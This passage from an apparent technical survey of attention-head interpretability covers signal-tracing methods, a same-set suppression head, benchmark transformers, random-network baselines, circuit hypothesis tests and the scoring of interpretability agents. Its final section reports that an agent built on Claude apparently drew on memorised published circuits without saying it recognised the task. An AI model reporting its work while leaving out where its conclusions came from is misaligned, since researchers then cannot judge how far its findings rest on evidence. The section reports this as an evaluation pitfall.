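The researchers also used these directions to roughly explain the attention score. They split a query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiplied each by the key. If the parts gave 2, 5 and 3 at the correct box, order and identity would explain 7 of the 10 points. In the example they show, identity contributed more than order, but the two didn't explain the whole score. The split also revealed partial mistakes that might not be visible in the final attention weights, such as an order signal that favoured the wrong box. If the order and identity directions overlap, the result depends on which set the researchers remove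 first.

### Signals that cause attention

Contrastive covariance finds only properties that someone thought to test. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) takes the candidate directions from the head's weights, so it needs neither an autoencoder nor a second prompt. For one head attending to one token, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had written nothing in those directions. They call what the components write in those directions a *signal*.

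The directions come from a singular value decomposition of W_QK:

```
W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ
score_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k) (v_k · x_j) / √d
```

Each piece of the score depends on one direction in the residual stream at the current position and one at the attended position. These directions don't depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. The search works well only if a few pieces account for most of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that they very often do in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

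It is harder to establish whether the directions correspond to features, because singular directions on the same side of the matrix are always at right angles to each other and features need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that several features can align with these directions only if the features are nearly at right angles to each other. It proves that alignment occurs under certain conditions and confirms, in GPT-2 and Pythia, predictions that follow from alignment.

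The 2025 method deals with the softmax by replacing the attention weight with a simpler quantity, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This relative score is positive for any token that receives more than an even share of the attention. Removing enough signals to bring it to zero therefore guarantees that the token gets no more than an even share.

But the reverse does not hold. With scores of 2, 4 and −4, the first token has a relative score of 2, because the other two average 0, but its attention weight is only 0.12, well below one third. The method would keep removing signals from a token that already gets little of the head's attention, so it would list components that the attention did not depend on.

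*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by working with the real attention weight. The method treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate, and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate adds to the weight, given all the competing tokens. It removes candidates, starting with the largest contributors, until the weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the search for the heads that wrote the signals. The table shows the average size of the resulting circuits for the indirect-object task.

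| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, 2026 method | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

A smaller circuit is easier to study, but it can leave out real causes. In the "Mary Sue" example, suppose "Sue" has one competitor with a score of 6, which gives "Sue" a weight of 0.89. Removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key lowers the score from 8.1 to 3.0 and the weight to 0.05. The search would stop there, so the circuit would omit the match between the aunt-or-uncle features, even though it contributed 2 points to the score.

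### The same head, attending for different reasons

Signals found in this way have no names, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from texts in which it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if a model acting as judge accepted the description more often for such texts than for random ones. By this test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient because a vague description can pass it. Franco and colleagues say that it separates signal from noise rather than measuring how good a description is.

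Their most interesting result concerns head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of Wang and colleagues' name movers. The circuits for the indirect-object task fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening phrase. This head moved the correct name to the end of the prompt in both groups, but the signals entering its query pointed in partly opposite directions in the two groups.

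In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Another head wrote the same feature at "to", and the name mover attended to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions matched. When the correct name came first in the pair, this feature couldn't identify it, and the name mover relied on more general signs of parallel structure. Franco and colleagues' result fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model keeps track of which side of "and" a name was on, and the two groups used quite different methods.

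"Name mover" accurately describes what this head does in both cases, but each case needs a different explanation of why the head attends to the right name. This division doesn't carry over to other models. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt rather than by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the same components often received different signals in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

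### Errors and competing positions

All these methods leave part of the score unexplained. With autoencoders, the errors in the query and the key compound because the score is the product of the two. If an autoencoder's features supply 90 percent of a query and 90 percent of a key, the pairs of features account for only 81 percent of the score. The search through singular directions avoids this error because its pieces add up exactly to the score, but many of the pieces have no convincing description. It also stops at MLP layers, so if an MLP wrote the signal, the circuit doesn't show what caused the MLP to write it.

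A complete explanation of one score would still not explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. In the "Mary Sue" example, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key lowers the score for "Sue" from 8.1 to 5.9. With the same list of feature pairs for "Sue", this lowers the weight on "Sue" from 0.89 to 0.48 against a competitor with a score of 6, but only from 0.998 to 0.98 against a competitor with a score of 2.

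Some large terms in such a list may not matter. Ranking terms by size can put an interaction between a query feature and the key-side bias at the top, even though it mostly cancels in the softmax because all the keys share it. Comparing the lists for two positions would reveal the problem. Kamath and colleagues have attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the attributions that kept a head from attending elsewhere and must look for them by hand.

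Contrastive covariance and the 2026 search deal with part of this. Contrastive covariance is built on differences between keys, and the search measures each signal's effect on the actual attention weight. Neither gives a rule for which token will get the most attention on a new text. Attributions for single pairs of positions would also miss the priority rules that Luger and colleagues hope to find. If a head attends to one kind of token, and to another kind only when the first is absent, its attributions on two texts could make it appear to do two unrelated jobs.

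## Controls for testing a reading, with a worked case

To test a reading, a researcher has to derive a new prediction from it and look for a result that would prove it wrong, because a list of feature pairs only explains attention the researcher has already seen. The table gives a control for each of the six assumptions behind a reading, and a case in which that control revealed something the attention map did not show.

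| Assumption | Control | Result that refutes the reading | Where it made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Position*: the attended vector is about the token there | Find which earlier heads wrote the features that raise the score | The features came from a different token | A head attended to the word "a" because of Zambia (the worked case below) |
| *Weight*: a large weight means a large effect | Multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head moves | The most attended position contributes little | BERT's heavy attention to separators moves little |
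| *Cause*: the reader has named the right property | Use prompts in which rival properties disagree | The attention, or its effect, follows the rival property | GPT-2 small tracks a name's side of "and", not its distance (Kissane and colleagues) |
| *Unit*: the head is the right thing to describe | Look for the same behaviour in other heads | Other heads show it too | One query component controls attention to recent tokens in several heads (Bushnaq and colleagues) |
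| *Sample*: the prompts represent the head's usual text | Run the head on a large random sample and count how often the label fits | The label fits few of the texts on which the head is active | A head that seemed only to harm GPT-2 small turned out to suppress copying (McDougall and colleagues) |
| *Use*: later layers need the output | Remove the output and compare the damage with that from removing random heads | The damage is no greater | Few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters depends little on induction heads (Yin and Steinhardt) |

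Some of these results mean little without a baseline. A head that matches grammar has to do so more often than one that always attends at a fixed offset, and swapping a few chosen directions in a key has to move more attention than swapping random ones.

### The same-set suppression head

Luger and colleagues applied several of these controls to a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. On both the query and key sides, the tokens with the most attention are mostly places, with some people and team names. The attention maps did not suggest a clear rule. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". Jason Kidd is a basketball player best known for playing for the Nets, so a head that linked teams to their own players would have done the reverse. In another text, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real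 laugh".

The basketball text suggested that the head might attend to whatever does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

Two sentences written with a hypothesis in mind are weak evidence, so they generated 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and said that all five were in a certain country, but one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head's attention favoured one of the five cities at random, it would favour the foreign one 20 percent of the time.

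This shows where the head attends in such sentences, but not why. The foreign city is the odd one out in its list, and an earlier layer might have marked it as out of place. A head that attended to anything with that mark could produce the same 98 percent without comparing cities with countries.

A second test avoids this problem because it uses no lists. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country in the phrase "The country X", and its key for each city in "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then compared the directions of the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

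| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

The last row shows that the head does not simply inherit the pattern from its input. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in slightly similar directions, but the head's query and key matrices reverse this. The head therefore compares the country with the city and lowers the scores of cities that match. Luger and colleagues call this *same-set suppression*.

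The softmax turns this suppression into attention to the outsider. Suppose the four matching cities each have a scaled score of −3 and the foreign city has a score of 0. Ignoring all other tokens, the foreign city receives 0.83 of the attention and each of the others about 0.04, although nothing about the foreign city raised its score. A reader who saw only the attention map would probably say the head detects outsiders.

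Subtracting the averages also removes any general tendency this head has to attend from one place to another. The cosines therefore show how the head treats matching and non-matching cities differently, but not why it attends to places at all.

### From invented sentences to ordinary text

Luger and colleagues then returned to the puzzling attention from "Ivory" to "a". They split the score into contributions from pairs of features, and the largest came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. This resembles the invented sentences, where a country attended to a city that did not fit, except that here the country that did not fit was the one attending.

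If the rule applies, replacing "Ivory Coast" with something Zambian should weaken the attention to "a".

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | median 0.27 |

The results for Zambia and Lusaka match the rule's predictions, and so does the fact that most of the other countries stayed well above those two. But a median of 0.27 means that for about half of these other countries, attention fell by more than two thirds even though the country was still foreign to the text. Same-set suppression explains why Zambia scores lower than other countries, but not why Ivory Coast scores so much higher.

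Luger and colleagues then traced how a Zambian feature had reached the word "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked the model's heads by their attention from "a" to that word and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the same-set head reads in its keys. This is K-composition, as in an induction head. Looking at the tokens on the map would not have explained the attention, because the relevant information came from a different word.

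### What the case leaves open

The head's ordinary examples were still hard to interpret once the rule was known. Some had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues would have had to look more closely to tell whether many of the rest fitted the rule. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places. They don't report how often the rule holds on ordinary text, so the 98 percent applies only to sentences of one invented form. A sweep over many kinds of sets, like the sweep over years that revealed the limit at 1986 in another head, would show how far the rule extends.

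The larger gap is that the evidence doesn't show what the head moves or whether the model uses it. Luger and colleagues do not report ablating this head or measuring its effect on the model's predictions. Their evidence would look the same if the head's output had no effect on later layers. To find out, a researcher could replace the head's output with its average on the sentences about cities, check whether the model becomes less likely to continue with a correction, and compare the result with the effect of replacing random heads in the same layer. If nothing changed, other heads might have compensated, so the researcher would need to run the follow-up experiments used for other apparently idle heads.

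The earlier head's role also needs to be tested with an intervention. Its weights show that it can write the Zambian features, and its map shows that it attended to the right word. If it supplied those features, removing its output at "a" should reduce the attention weight of 0.87. If that weight stayed the same, the features must also have reached "a" by another route.

### Transformers with a known program

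Nobody knows in advance what a head in an ordinary language model does, so a control can contradict a reading but can't show how often a method of reading heads gives the right answer. To measure that, researchers need models whose workings they already know.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program from the transformer. The paper compares the usual practice of developing methods without such a check to developing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. It concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

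Compiled transformers differ from trained ones in ways that could make a method look better or worse than it is. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap. They therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. Most of the algorithms come from compiled programs, and one is a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between names.

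The training builds on an earlier method that assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer, such as a head. The method patches a step in the program and the corresponding part of the transformer with values from another input, and trains the transformer to give the same output as the program. Gupta and colleagues found a flaw in this method. Suppose a network with three parts should compute 3x + 2 using only the first part. The second part could add x and the third subtract x. The output would be correct, and patching the first part would have the predicted effect, but patching either of the other parts alone would change the output, because they also process the input.

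In practice, transformers trained with the earlier method agreed with the program every time researchers patched the assigned parts, but parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues removed most of this influence by also patching the unassigned parts during training and penalising any change in the output. Likewise, a test of a head's reading that intervenes only on that head can succeed perfectly even when other heads perform part of the same function.

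Gupta and colleagues scored five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models, whose algorithms were known. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other methods and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, which is based on integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it beat here.

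Part of that ranking may come from the benchmark itself. Three of the methods use ordinary gradients, and the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models matched their programs perfectly. When Gupta and colleagues set parts of the models to zero instead of patching them, some parts outside the circuits had an effect after all. They suggest that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, though zero ablation is also unreliable. Each model performs only one small task, so the benchmark can't show how well a method works on a head that performs several.

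### Untrained networks as a comparison

Another check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability methods can make comparable errors, and proposes a test:

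1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as accuracy.
2. Apply it in the same way to B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The resulting p-value is small if random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random copies does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

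The paper tried this on *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict a property of the text from a model's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can use them to learn which words tend to be nouns or appear in bad reviews.

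A successful probe may show only that information about the words was preserved, which can happen even in an untrained attention layer. The problem is milder for attention maps, since the best of the trained heads in Htut and colleagues' survey matched grammar much better than heads with random weights.

### Statistical tests of circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between heads, MLP layers, the input and the output.

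- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit alone and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: every connection matters more than a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two compiled transformers and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

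| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing between names, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. Failures need careful interpretation, especially on the equivalence test, which counts how often the full model outscores the circuit, but not by how much. A circuit that achieved 99 percent of the model's logit difference on every prompt would therefore fail. A pass is not conclusive either, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

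The failures of minimality are more informative. Some connections in these published circuits were evidently not needed to match the model, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the name circuit's connections and about half of the year circuit's with little effect on the match.

Even so, the circuits are far from arbitrary, since both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The two circuits from small models matched their full models better than random circuits containing 30 percent of the connections.

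Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage caused by removing it. For both GPT-2 tasks, patching the circuit with values from altered prompts did more damage than patching the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. A large drop in performance can therefore depend on the replacement values as well as on the importance of the circuit. The tests also don't check the labels on individual heads, so a circuit could pass all three even if every description of what its heads do was wrong.

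### Different explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks were simple layers of neurons without attention heads, and they learned logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

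A network could compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and combine the answers. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so we should be able to tell them apart by examining the network's internals.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found that the usual criteria did not distinguish between candidate explanations. Two different algorithms each predicted the effect of every intervention perfectly, and each fitted several sets of neurons. When they started from subsets of the network instead, they found many that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, each with several valid interpretations.

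It is uncertain how much of this ambiguity exists in attention heads. A language model processes far more varied inputs than four combinations of true and false, which gives researchers more chances to tell two explanations apart. But it also has many more parts that could perform the same function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms could each produce a behaviour, and adds that preferring simple explanations doesn't always help, since many incompatible circuits can remain after selecting for both accuracy and small size.

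A reading of an attention head is thus most convincing when it passes a test that a specific rival reading would have failed, as in Kissane and colleagues' experiment.

### Scoring automated interpreters against published labels

Language models can now do this kind of research, so their conclusions need checking. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent could request attention maps, read outputs through the unembedding, and run patching experiments on its own prompts. It proposed, tested and revised several hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. A second model, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published labels for that circuit.

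The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones. But a simpler system that wrote its description in one pass from a fixed set of results, without being able to test anything, did about as well. The scoring is also lenient for some circuits. For example, the year circuit has only two labels, so random matching would be right about half the time.

Haklay and colleagues traced some of the disagreements to problems with the published labels. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head after studying it on a task of choosing between names. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label describes something the head often does, but an agent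 that didn't use it would have received a lower score even though its description was more accurate.

Agreement with published labels can also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any results, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and its descriptions mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader would not have noticed from the output alone that it might be remembering the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

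Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to see how much the systems relied on evidence. Accuracy on the name circuit fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the systems could still detect the pattern through the noise or because they partly knew the answer.

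Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK circuits, or their OV circuits, should barely change the model's predictions. They measured the change for every pair of heads in five of the circuits. They then scored, from −1 to 1, how much closer heads were by this measure to others in their own group than to heads in other groups.

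| Grouping of the heads | Range of scores over five circuits |
|---|---|
| Random groups | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Published groups | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Agent, average over runs | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| One-pass system, average over runs | −0.09 to 0.02 |

The published groups score higher than random ones in every circuit, so the labels reflect something about how the heads behave. Their scores are still low on this scale, and close to zero for one circuit. Many heads with the same label are evidently not interchangeable, perhaps partly because heads in different layers receive different inputs. The score also measures only the grouping, so it would be just as high if researchers put the right heads together but misdescribed what they do.
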